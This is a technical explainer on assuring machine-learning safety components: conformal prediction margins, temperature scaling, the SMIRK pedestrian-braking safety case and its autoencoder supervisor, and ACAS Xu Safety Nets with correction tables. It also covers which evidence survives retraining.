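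The wrappers also gave a range for each cell type's share of a blood sample. Most ranges contained the true share, but some were too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest this may be because the calibration cases were not independent, since the roughly 2.3 million measurements came from only 33 donors.

In another sample, the network was right and the manual labels were wrong. The wrapper still reported high uncertainty because it had learned from similar manual labels. A wrapper's calibration labels therefore need their own audit.

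### Conformal prediction in a walking robot

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction to help a four-legged robot avoid chairs. A pretrained network draws boxes around the chairs, but a box may not cover the whole chair. The system enlarges every box by a fixed margin without changing the network. Developers choose the margin as follows:

1. They collect about 400 calibration rooms in which they know the position of every chair.
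2. For each room, they find the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every chair from all the tested viewpoints.
3. They sort the 400 margins from smallest to largest.
4. They choose a margin high enough in the list for the desired level of safety.

If a new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, the margin it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions in the ranking. The 341st smallest margin is therefore enough with a probability of at least 341/401, or about 85%. In general, developers with n calibration cases and an allowed error rate ε choose the value at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This gives the *coverage guarantee*:

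P(the result contains the truth) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds however good or bad the network is. A poor detector simply needs a larger margin.

However, the probability is an average over many possible calibration sets, while developers normally use only one. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured how coverage varies between calibration sets, using images of nine types of colon tissue. With a target of 90% and ten calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared. Dixit and colleagues allow for an unlucky calibration set by requiring 99% confidence that coverage reaches the target. For 400 rooms and a target of 85%, this means choosing roughly the 357th margin instead of the 341st.

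The final margin was 0.73 meters on each side of a box. Margins that wide could block much of an 8-by-8-meter room, so the system blocks only the area where boxes from successive viewpoints overlap, which shrinks as the robot moves. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot stayed safe in 90% of the trials. With a simpler calibration method, which gave a margin of 0.02 meters, it hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85% target by themselves, because 27 successes show only that the true success rate is at least about 76%, at 95% confidence.

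The simpler method averaged the errors over viewpoints. But larger boxes change the robot's route, so the robot sees the chairs from different positions. Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem by using the error from the worst viewpoint in each calibration room. Their guarantee still assumes that the obstacles do not move and that the robot knows its own position.

For an image classifier, conformal prediction usually returns a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". A 90% coverage guarantee across all images can still allow much lower coverage for one class. If one image in ten shows a pedestrian, coverage could be 60% for pedestrians and 93.3% for everything else. Developers can calibrate each class separately, but they need enough images of each class.

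### Temperature scaling

A classifier first computes a score z for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T before this conversion:

p(c) = exp(z_c / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

The sum runs over all classes k. Developers choose T so that the probabilities best fit the calibration set. A value above 1 makes the network less confident. For example, take scores of 3 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "empty road":

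| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (no change) | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| T = 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number preserves their order, so the winning class cannot change. Accuracy results and proofs about the winning class therefore still apply, but evidence that depends on the confidence value does not. With an 80% threshold for braking, the car would brake in the first row but not in the second, so the developers would have to choose a new threshold and repeat the tests that depend on it.

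### Which evidence survives

The base network's test results and proofs remain valid when developers add a wrapper, as long as the network receives the same kind of images as before. Those images can change if, for example, a robot takes a new route. Developers also need separate evidence for the wrapper.

| Artifact | When developers add a wrapper | When they later retrain the network |
|---|---|---|
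| Tests and proofs of the network's answers | Still hold | Lapse |
| Hazard analysis | Needs a review of wrong or missing uncertainty values | Needs another review |
| Definitions of factors and intended scope | New | Usually hold |
| Decision tree | New | Can stay, but may separate errors less well |
| Calibration images and labels | New | Still usable if nobody used them for retraining |
| Leaf bounds, conformal margin or temperature | New | Lapse until the developers recalculate them |
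| Tests of the wrapper's code | New | Hold if the interface stays the same |
| System tests that depend on uncertainty | New | Repeat |

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that the coverage guarantee also depends on error-free software. A wrapper is easier to trace than a network because its decision tree and lookup table are ordinary code, so developers can write low-level requirements for them and trace each function in the usual way. But some wrappers use a second network to detect rain in the image, and that network has the same traceability problem as the first.

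The system also needs a requirement for how to use the uncertainty estimate. Groß, Adler and colleagues describe a component that replaces the network's output with a worst-case value when the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. In their example, a car estimates how well the vehicle ahead can brake on the current road surface. When the estimate is too uncertain, the car assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake as hard as physically possible and keeps a longer distance.

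Retraining makes the old calibration invalid because it was based on the old network's errors. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured the effect on language models in *Continual Calibration*. They calibrated conformal prediction for 90% coverage, trained the models on a series of new tasks and kept the old thresholds. In the most pronounced case, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its original value, so testing accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem.

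In another of their results, coverage on one task fell from 87% to 34% while accuracy changed by only two points. This is less convincing than it looks because the model's accuracy had been just 30% with three possible answers, which is no better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Shihab and colleagues also compared ways to repair the calibration after training one model on a mixed series of tasks:

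| Calibration after retraining | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| Keep the old thresholds | 33.1 points |
| New threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 points |
| One new threshold for all tasks | 5.6 points |
| New threshold for each task, from 200 examples each | 1.8 points |
| New threshold for each task, from 1,000 examples each | 1.1 points |

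Recalibrating therefore takes much less work than building a new calibration set. The developers of the pedestrian detector could run the retrained network on the same 1,000 dry daylight images, if these had not been used in the retraining, and count the errors again. If the network now missed pedestrians in six of them, the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 1.2%, and the car could no longer rely on the camera alone under the 0.5% requirement.

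### When operating conditions differ from the calibration set

Even with an unchanged network, a bound applies only to conditions like those in the calibration set. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with conformal prediction set for 90% coverage. On test patients from the original dataset, four models reached the target. On patients from a different hospital dataset, coverage was 21% to 25% for all five.

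Developers can collect labeled examples from the new conditions and use them to recalibrate, or to train a separate model that checks the original network, as in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026). Both options keep the network's own evidence, but they take time and produce new artifacts to trace.

Other versions of conformal prediction give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, or adjust the threshold during use. Adjusting the threshold requires feedback on whether earlier predictions were right, and a car may never receive that feedback after missing a pedestrian. Because the threshold changes over time, an auditor would also need a log of every value.

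If the calibration data has no labels, developers can use the network's own predictions instead. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee that depends on the network's accuracy. That accuracy is uncertain in new conditions, so the guarantee is a poor basis for a safety requirement.

The uncertainty wrapper checks whether the car is still within the intended scope. It can compare GPS coordinates and other measurements with fixed limits, or compare recent inputs with the development data, an approach that Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* demonstrates with traffic signs. Fixed limits work only for conditions that developers chose to measure. For example, GPS can show that a car has left Germany, but not that the person ahead is wearing a costume unlike anything in the calibration images.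 To catch such cases, developers can add a supervisor that rejects unfamiliar images, as in the pedestrian braking system SMIRK.

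## SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with an added input supervisor

SMIRK is an open-source research system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. RISE, a Swedish research institute, leads the project and forbids using the software in real vehicles. SMIRK combines an object detector with a supervisor, which stops the car from braking for objects unlike those in the training images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case that follows the AMLAS stages and includes many test results with and without the supervisor.

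### From the radar signal to the brakes

The radar, camera and car all exist inside a commercial driving simulator, Pro-SiVIC. SMIRK works in six steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit it if neither changed speed or direction.
2. If the answer is less than 4 seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 meters in that time.
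3. The detector, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million weights, draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.
4. If there is a box, the supervisor checks whether its contents resemble the training data.
5. Hand-written rules check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
6. If the result passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The operational design domain is a country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The simulator has eight pedestrian models. Five plain shapes (sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) represent all other objects.

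### One chain from a hazard to a test result

The hazard analysis found two hazards. In the first, SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. In the second, *ghost braking*, SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The supervisor exists to prevent ghost braking, and an auditor can follow that hazard through these records:

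| Level | Record in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Ghost braking |
| System requirement | SYS-SAF-REQ1: brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Machine-learning requirement | SYS-ML-REQ2: reject false detections that do not resemble the training data |
| Performance requirement | SYS-PER-REQ3: false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 meters |
| Data requirement | DAT-REL-REQ7: other objects in the images must be of types that can appear in the operational design domain |
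| Dataset | Verification data: 208,884 images, with cubes and pyramids as the other objects |
| Model test | Detector alone: 330 false positives in 158,066 images, or 0.21% (fail). With supervisor: 23, or 0.015% (pass) |
| System tests | TC-OS-26 to TC-OS-38: a shape is on a collision course, and SMIRK does not brake in any of the 13 tests |

The project team adapted many of these requirements from an earlier case study, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran the verification tests.

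A box counts as a false positive if it overlaps the true one too little, even when the object is a real pedestrian. The supervisor rejected every cube and pyramid. The 23 remaining false positives are badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, so braking for them would be correct.

The chain has two weak points. The matrix that links machine-learning requirements to data requirements has no column for DAT-BAL-REQ3, which calls for images both with and without pedestrians. Testing for ghost braking requires images without pedestrians. The 0.1% limit also depends on the mix of images. Only about 4% of the images within 80 meters show no pedestrian. If half of them did, the detector's false-positive rate would be about 2.6% instead of 0.21%.

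### How the supervisor computes its score

The supervisor is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. SMIRK's version compresses its input to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original size. It learned to do this from the detector's training images, so it should reconstruct familiar pedestrians well and unfamiliar objects badly. The score is the average squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x′, taken over all n values in the image:

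score = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If the score exceeds 0.004, the supervisor rejects the detection.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This helped detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed the score too little because most of the image was background. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. The best was to stretch the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The supervisor's input therefore depends on where the detector draws its box.

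SMIRK's developers chose the supervisor's threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly equaled the number of unfamiliar objects in the validation data. Under this rule, the supervisor accepts about one unfamiliar object for every pedestrian it wrongly rejects. The rule gives both errors equal weight, although the hazard analysis rates them differently. If cylinders appear in 0.23% of the 27,843 validation images, as in the development data as a whole, the threshold also depends on only about 64 images of a single unfamiliar shape.

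The supervisor ignores objects less than 10 meters away because the scores of pedestrians and cylinders overlapped too much at close range. Once it has rejected an object, SMIRK treats that object as unfamiliar in every later image, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

### The supervisor's own evidence

The supervisor is meant to satisfy SYS-ML-REQ2 and, through it, SYS-PER-REQ3. The evidence for it consists of the model tests with the supervisor switched on, the system tests with shapes, and plots of the validation scores at four distance ranges.

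This evidence is less complete than the detector's. The safety case has 34 numbered artifacts, including a development log for the detector, but the autoencoder's training settings appear only in the description of the component. No requirement directly limits how many real pedestrians the supervisor may reject. The part of the safety argument that covers requirements cites the supervisor's design as support for SYS-ML-REQ2, and test results for it enter the argument only at the deployment stage.

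### What changed when the supervisor was added

Adding the supervisor changed neither the detector's weights nor its boxes, so the old results still describe the detector correctly. They no longer describe when the car brakes. On the verification data, the results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-PER-REQ1: pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
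| SYS-PER-REQ2: pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| SYS-PER-REQ3: false positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| SYS-PER-REQ4: sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The supervisor fixed the one failure, but it also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 meters from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. However, SYS-PER-REQ4 as written allows failures in at most 1% of sequences, while the test report allows 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, but SMIRK with the supervisor meets only the 3% limit. An auditor who read only the verdict would miss the mismatch between the test report and the requirement.

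The average also hides a difference between pedestrians. The verification data contain a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The supervisor caused 2,762 additional misses:

| Pedestrian | Additional misses |
|---|---|
| Construction worker | 2,546 |
| Child | 203 |
| Businesswoman | 13 |

The likely reason is that the training images show only two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. In the internal test data, which show a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes, the supervisor caused only 21 additional misses in about 135,000 images of pedestrians.

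All of the additional misses are within 50 meters. The three pedestrians follow the same routes, so each should appear in about 29,000 images at that range. The construction worker's miss rate there is therefore nearly 9%, above the 7% limit for all pedestrians together. SYS-ROB-REQ4 requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, so construction workers needed a separate check. Borg and colleagues separately checked only children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 meters.

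The construction worker also illustrates a general problem with supervisors that measure whether an input is unfamiliar rather than whether the network's answer is wrong. The detector alone missed the worker in at most 54 images, so nearly all of the supervisor's rejections of the worker overruled a correct detection.

One argument for accepting this trade-off is that a driver can brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but cannot counteract ghost braking. The argument is weaker when the driver is distracted, which is when emergency braking is most useful.

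### When both components are wrong

In the published design, the supervisor can cancel braking but never start it, so it cannot correct a missed pedestrian. An earlier description of the project, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), had presented the supervisor as protection against missed pedestrians.

Ghost braking happens only when the detector and the supervisor are both wrong about the same object. Suppose the detector mistakes 5% of objects for pedestrians and the supervisor accepts 10% of all objects. If the errors are independent, the car brakes for 0.5% of objects. But the objects that the detector mistakes for pedestrians may also resemble the supervisor's training data. If the supervisor accepts 60% of them, the car brakes for 3% of objects.

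Such overlap is plausible in SMIRK because both networks learned from the same images. A shop mannequin, for example, could fool the detector and be easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. The tests with cubes and pyramids provide little evidence about such cases because these shapes do not look like people.

### Tests to repeat after adding a supervisor

If a team added such a supervisor to a system that had already passed its tests, it would have to repeat these:

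- **Braking for pedestrians (TC-OS-1 to TC-OS-25).** The supervisor could now prevent braking.
- **Not braking for shapes (TC-OS-26 to TC-OS-38).** Any improvement should appear here.
- **Randomly varied copies of these 38 tests.** They change each numerical setting by up to 10%.
- **Processing speed (TC-RBT-3).** The supervisor adds a second network to the calculation.
- **Model tests for SYS-PER-REQ1 to SYS-PER-REQ4.** The team should also repeat them for each group of pedestrians.

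The evidence for SYS-PER-REQ5, which allows position errors of up to 50 centimeters, would remain valid. The largest error among all the detector's verified boxes was 12.8 centimeters, and removing some boxes cannot increase that maximum.

The system tests ran SMIRK with the supervisor in place. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 basic pedestrian tests but hit the pedestrian in two. In TC-OS-5, a pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 meters away, and the car hardly slowed from 16 meters per second. In TC-OS-9, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 meters per second before the collision. Both tests count as passes because they require only that SMIRK start braking. The slowest calculation took 51.6 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond limit.

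These tests could easily miss the problem with the construction worker, who appears in four basic tests and four varied copies. If SMIRK failed to brake in one in ten encounters with the worker, it would still have a 43% chance of passing all eight tests.

### If the developers retrained the detector

Suppose the developers retrained SMIRK's detector on noisy images to make it more robust, and left the supervisor unchanged. The letters in this table are labels from the safety case.

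| Artifacts | After retraining |
|---|---|
| System safety requirements [A], operating environment [B], system description [C], requirements allocated to the component [E], operational scenarios [EE] | Keep, if the operational design domain stays the same |
| Machine-learning safety requirements [H] and their validation [J] | Add a measurable requirement for the noise and review it |
| Data requirements [L] and their justification [M] | Revise to allow noisy images |
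| Development data [N], data generation log [Q], data validation results [S] | Extend to cover the new images |
| Internal test data [O] and verification data [P] | Keep, if nobody used them to guide the retraining |
| Component description [D] | Update the supervisor's settings if they change |
| Model development log [U] and model [V] | Replace |
| Internal test results [X] and verification results [Z] | Replace |
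| Verification log [AA] | Update with the new tests |
| Log of erroneous behavior [DD] and integration test results [FF] | Replace |
| Written safety arguments [G], [K], [T], [Y], [CC], [HH] | Review and link to the new evidence |
| Templates for the arguments [F], [I], [R], [W], [BB], [GG] | Keep |

The new log would also need to record a new confidence threshold for the detector, because the current value, 0.448, comes from the old network's false positives on the validation set.

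Some noisy images would conflict with the existing requirement DAT-REL-REQ4, which allows only images that match the operational design domain. That domain excludes rain and dirt on the sensors. To use such images, the developers would have to either widen the domain and revisit the hazard analysis, or explain why they train on conditions in which SMIRK is not allowed to operate.

If the developers used the verification data to guide the retraining, they would need a new verification set, which could be hard to produce. The project has already assigned each of the simulator's eight pedestrian models to one of its three datasets, so a new set with unfamiliar pedestrians would require new models.

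The supervisor's results would also no longer apply, even though its weights had not changed. If the retrained detector drew looser boxes with more background, the supervisor's scores could rise. The supervisor would also receive images of pedestrians that the old detector had missed, and its behavior on those images is unknown.

The supervisor might cancel the benefit of the retraining. An autoencoder cannot store random noise in 1,024 numbers, so noise with standard deviation s adds roughly s² to the score. If color values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of about 0.063 would add 0.004, which is the entire threshold. Even if the retrained detector found a pedestrian in a noisy image, the supervisor could reject the detection. The developers would probably have to retrain the autoencoder or choose a new threshold, and then repeat the tests of the combined system.

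*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* describes plans for a later version of SMIRK that would retrain its networks every night to suit each car. SMIRK's developers would then have to make every replacement on this list each night, for different weights in every car.

### Limits of the evidence and later work

*SMIRK Dataset*, AI Sweden's web page for the images, describes the safety case as proof that the component has achieved its safety goals. That claim is too strong, even if limited to the simulator. The images vary little beyond what the developers' scripts add, so the detector has been exposed to very few kinds of non-pedestrian objects. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all shapes share another. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures could have changed the system test results. They also cite their own earlier finding that similar tests can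 give considerably different results in different simulators.

The safety case covers only the machine-learning component. RISE does not assess external tools and assumes that the surrounding development process meets ISO 26262. SMIRK relies on outside software for its detector and autoencoder, so a real car project would need evidence for that software as well.

An outside auditor can inspect more of SMIRK than of most commercial systems because the code, test reports and individual changes are public. Access to the images is less clear, because Socha, Borg and Henriksson describe the training data in *SMIRK* as publicly available, but AI Sweden offers the dataset to its partners.

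In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) say the original dataset does not represent inner-city crossings well enough because each scene has only one pedestrian. They created MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 crossing patterns with up to three pedestrians coming from each side, and used it to classify crossings in real videos.

MoreSMIRK does not extend the safety case to these scenes. Most of its patterns would violate DAT-REL-REQ5, which allows only one pedestrian per image. The rule that a rejected object stays rejected would also need to change, because it assumes only one object in the scene. With several pedestrians, SMIRK would have to track each person separately, or one wrong rejection could stop it from braking for somebody else.

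## Aircraft collision avoidance with a network and a correction table

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that recommend a maneuver when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers start from a table that gives the intended answer for every situation on a fixed list. If they replace the table with a neural network to save memory, they can find and correct all of the network's errors on that list, whereas SMIRK's developers could not list every image on which the detector fails.

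### A decision table too large for the aircraft

The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents. For turns it has five *advisories*: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The choice depends on seven inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advisory. Developers limit each input to a fixed set of values, and each combination of values is a *grid point*. For every grid point, an optimization program calculates a score for each advisory and stores it in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the highest score.

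The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Removing grid points where the scores change smoothly reduced it to 120 million points and about 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers need a version smaller than roughly 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the scores. The network gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million.

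The errors can be concentrated where they matter most, at the points that call for a turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five of the 45 smaller networks that Julian and colleagues trained to replace the single large one for faster answers. The networks agreed with the ACAS Xu tables on 92% to 99% of the points marked "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of the points that call for a turn. Some of this gap may be due to different versions of the table, since the networks date from an early prototype.

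A network's advisory can differ from the table's without being worse. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single large network of Julian and colleagues led to 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. They think the network did better because its scores vary smoothly between grid points. But simulations cover only some encounters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from collisions and found encounters in which an aircraft following the smaller networks collides with the intruder, even if its sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight.

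### The table as a complete specification

The ACAS X table gives an answer for every grid point, so each entry can serve as a low-level requirement of the kind that DO-178C expects. An assessor can trace any advisory at a grid point to one entry. The developers use the network only to store the table in less space, and they don't need it to handle situations missing from the training data. A pedestrian detector has no equivalent table, because nobody can write down the right answer for every image it might receive.

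A complete specification can still be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten safety properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks. Four failed in at least one of the five tables, including some that *Reluplex* (2017) had proved for particular networks. A system that matches the table exactly repeats any mistakes in it, so developers need separate evidence that the table prevents collisions.

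### How a Safety Net works

A *Safety Net* combines a network with a small correction table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use the following procedure. The developers carry out the first three steps before installation, and the aircraft's software carries out the others about once a second:

1. Train the network on every grid point in the original table.
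2. Run the trained network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's. This is the *sweep*.
3. Store each grid point where the two disagree, together with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest grid point.
5. Look for that point in the correction table. If it is there, return the stored advisory.
6. If it is not there, return the network's advisory.

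At every grid point, either the network's output matches the original table or the correction table contains the right entry, so the combined system matches the original table there. This holds for any network, because a worse network only requires a larger correction table. The correction table changes only outputs that differ from the specification, whereas SMIRK's supervisor overrode thousands of correct detections.

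Christensen and colleagues train and test the network on the same points. These are the only inputs it will ever receive, so separate test data would serve no purpose.

### The German Aerospace Center's results

An August 2026 study by Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) includes the first publicly available Safety Nets for this problem. The researchers used HCAS, which recommends turns, and VCAS, which recommends climbs and descents. Both are simplified open-source systems from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

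They compared networks with 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer, and one of three activation functions (the formula that each unit applies to its input). They also compared networks that learned the score of every advisory with networks that learned only which advisory is best, and trained each combination five times.

Networks with three to five layers and about 50 to 100 units per layer needed the smallest correction tables. Wider networks hardly improved the typical result, and their results varied more between training runs. In the smaller networks, learning only the best advisory cut the share of stored points at least tenfold. The simplest activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, did better than two newer ones. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits the abrupt changes between advisories in the table.

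In the best configurations, the networks alone gave the right advisory for at least 97% of the grid points. These are the final systems (1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes):

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers and units per layer | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Grid points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
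| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs. The HCAS total is about 860 times smaller, and the VCAS total is about 18 times smaller. Both systems would fit into the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. On an ordinary workstation processor, HCAS took about 20 microseconds to produce an answer and VCAS took about 46.

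The comparison is too favorable because the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger system. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36 million. A plain list with one byte per advisory would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the correction tables would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain list.

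Compression matters more for the full system. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to about 1,000 feet per second. A similar grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792. Christensen and colleagues caution that a Safety Net for the full system would be considerably larger than theirs, and nobody yet knows what share of those points a small network would get right.

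A network may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues converted the five ACAS Xu tables for turns into *binary decision diagrams*, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that share their common parts. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly, and each takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for each original table.

The diagrams and the final Safety Nets store only the best advisory. The real ACAS Xu also uses the scores, averaging them over several possible positions when the sensors are uncertain and combining them when there is more than one intruder. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams therefore cannot directly handle several intruders. The same limit applies to a Safety Net whose network has learned only the best advisory.

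### Checking boxes instead of grid points

An earlier design, from *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021), used the inputs without rounding them. Its developers divided the input space into boxes with a grid point at each corner. They used formal verification to find which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at one or more of the box's corners. The developers stored the failed boxes, and in flight the system used the original table inside them.

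Damour and colleagues kept both speeds fixed and assumed the aircraft were at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast but approximate tool settled most of them in about 15 minutes. The rest needed exact tools, which ran for 48 to 63 hours per design.

| | Grid points (Christensen and colleagues) | Boxes (Damour and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| At a grid point | The table's advisory for that point | The table's advisory for that point or another corner of the same box |
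| Between grid points | The table's advisory for the nearest grid point | The table's advisory for one of the surrounding corners |
| Work after retraining | Run the network on every grid point | Repeat the proofs for every box |

In about 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that one. The guarantee is looser in the others. For example, if the advisory is a strong left turn at one corner and clear of conflict at the rest, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, even close to the left-turn corner.

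Rounding removes this freedom but can change an aircraft's calculated position. HCAS divides directions into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 7,000 feet, this can shift the intruder's calculated position sideways by up to about 550 feet. Bak and Tran count two aircraft at the same altitude as having a near mid-air collision if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

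Whether rounding follows the specification depends on what the original system does between grid points. Christensen and colleagues say that it interpolates between the scores of neighboring points, and that rounding departs from this. Julian and colleagues, like Boniol and colleagues, describe a system that uses the nearest grid point. Developers would need to resolve this disagreement before claiming agreement with the specification between grid points.

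### Retraining the network in a Safety Net

This invented system has eight grid points. Its developers retrain the network on slightly wrong distances to make it less sensitive to sensor errors. Bold type marks disagreements with the specification.

| Position of the intruder | Specification | Base network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet, on the left | Strong right | Strong right | Strong right |
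| 1,000 feet, on the right | Strong left | **Weak left** | Strong left |
| 5,000 feet, on the left | Strong right | Strong right | **Weak right** |
| 5,000 feet, on the right | Strong left | Strong left | Strong left |
| 20,000 feet, on the left | Weak right | **Clear of conflict** | Weak right |
| 20,000 feet, on the right | Weak left | Weak left | Weak left |
| 50,000 feet, on the left | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict |
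| 50,000 feet, on the right | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict |

The base network matches the specification at six of the eight points, so it needs two corrections. The retrained network matches it at seven, but its one error is new, at 5,000 feet on the left. With the old correction table, the aircraft would turn too weakly there. The developers therefore repeat the sweep, add the missing entry and remove the two old ones. The combined system then matches the specification at all eight points again.

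The old entries in the correction table would have done no harm, because they copy the specification. Only missing entries are dangerous, and the developers need the whole sweep to find them. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from a network and retrained it, the advisories changed in scattered places across the input range. Checking only the situations that the retraining was meant to improve would therefore miss some new errors.

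The new sweep replaces the old evidence about the network, because the old sweep report, the old correction table and any proofs computed from the old weights all describe the base network. The specification and the evidence for it still apply, as do the tests of the sweep program. Simulations of the complete system can also remain valid, because the old and new versions give the same advisory for every input. The developers know this only from the new sweep, which does not cover changes in memory use or running time.

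The retraining has not made the aircraft less sensitive to sensor errors, because the correction table restores the old advisory wherever the retrained network departs from the specification. Retraining can make a Safety Net smaller or faster, but the developers have to change the specification and justify the new one to change how the aircraft responds.

Repeating the sweep takes little time compared with training. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) ran a similar network on all 860,672 of its grid points in less than a second. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured, a sweep of VCAS would take about half an hour, while training its networks took 269 hours.

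A system can pass the sweep and still be too large. In VCAS, each stored point takes about 280 bytes. If retraining reduced the share of correct points from 97.77% to 95%, the correction tables would grow to about 510 megabytes and fill nearly all of the flight management computer's memory.

The developers must also keep each network together with its own correction table. DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest* defines a file that lists both, with rules for checking it. For example, at least one network or correction table must cover every allowed input, and the versions must be compatible. Some rules need a separate checking program because the file format cannot enforce them. A stricter record would store a fingerprint of the network's weights in the correction table, so that the software could block startup if the pair didn't match.

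### The argument for EASA's objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists objectives for developers of machine-learning systems in a concept paper, which it is now revising. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net fully or partly meets 11 of them. These are some of the main ones:

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Christensen and colleagues' argument |
|---|---|---|
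| LM-04 | Measurable limits on how much worse the model may do on new inputs | The sweep covers every allowed grid point, so there are no new inputs |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | The sweep compares every answer with the specification |
| LM-13 | Evidence that the model is robust in adverse conditions | The sweep includes all extreme and unusual points within the operational design domain |
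| IMP-11 | Verification of the model once it is part of the larger component | The sweep and the correction table cover the combined component |

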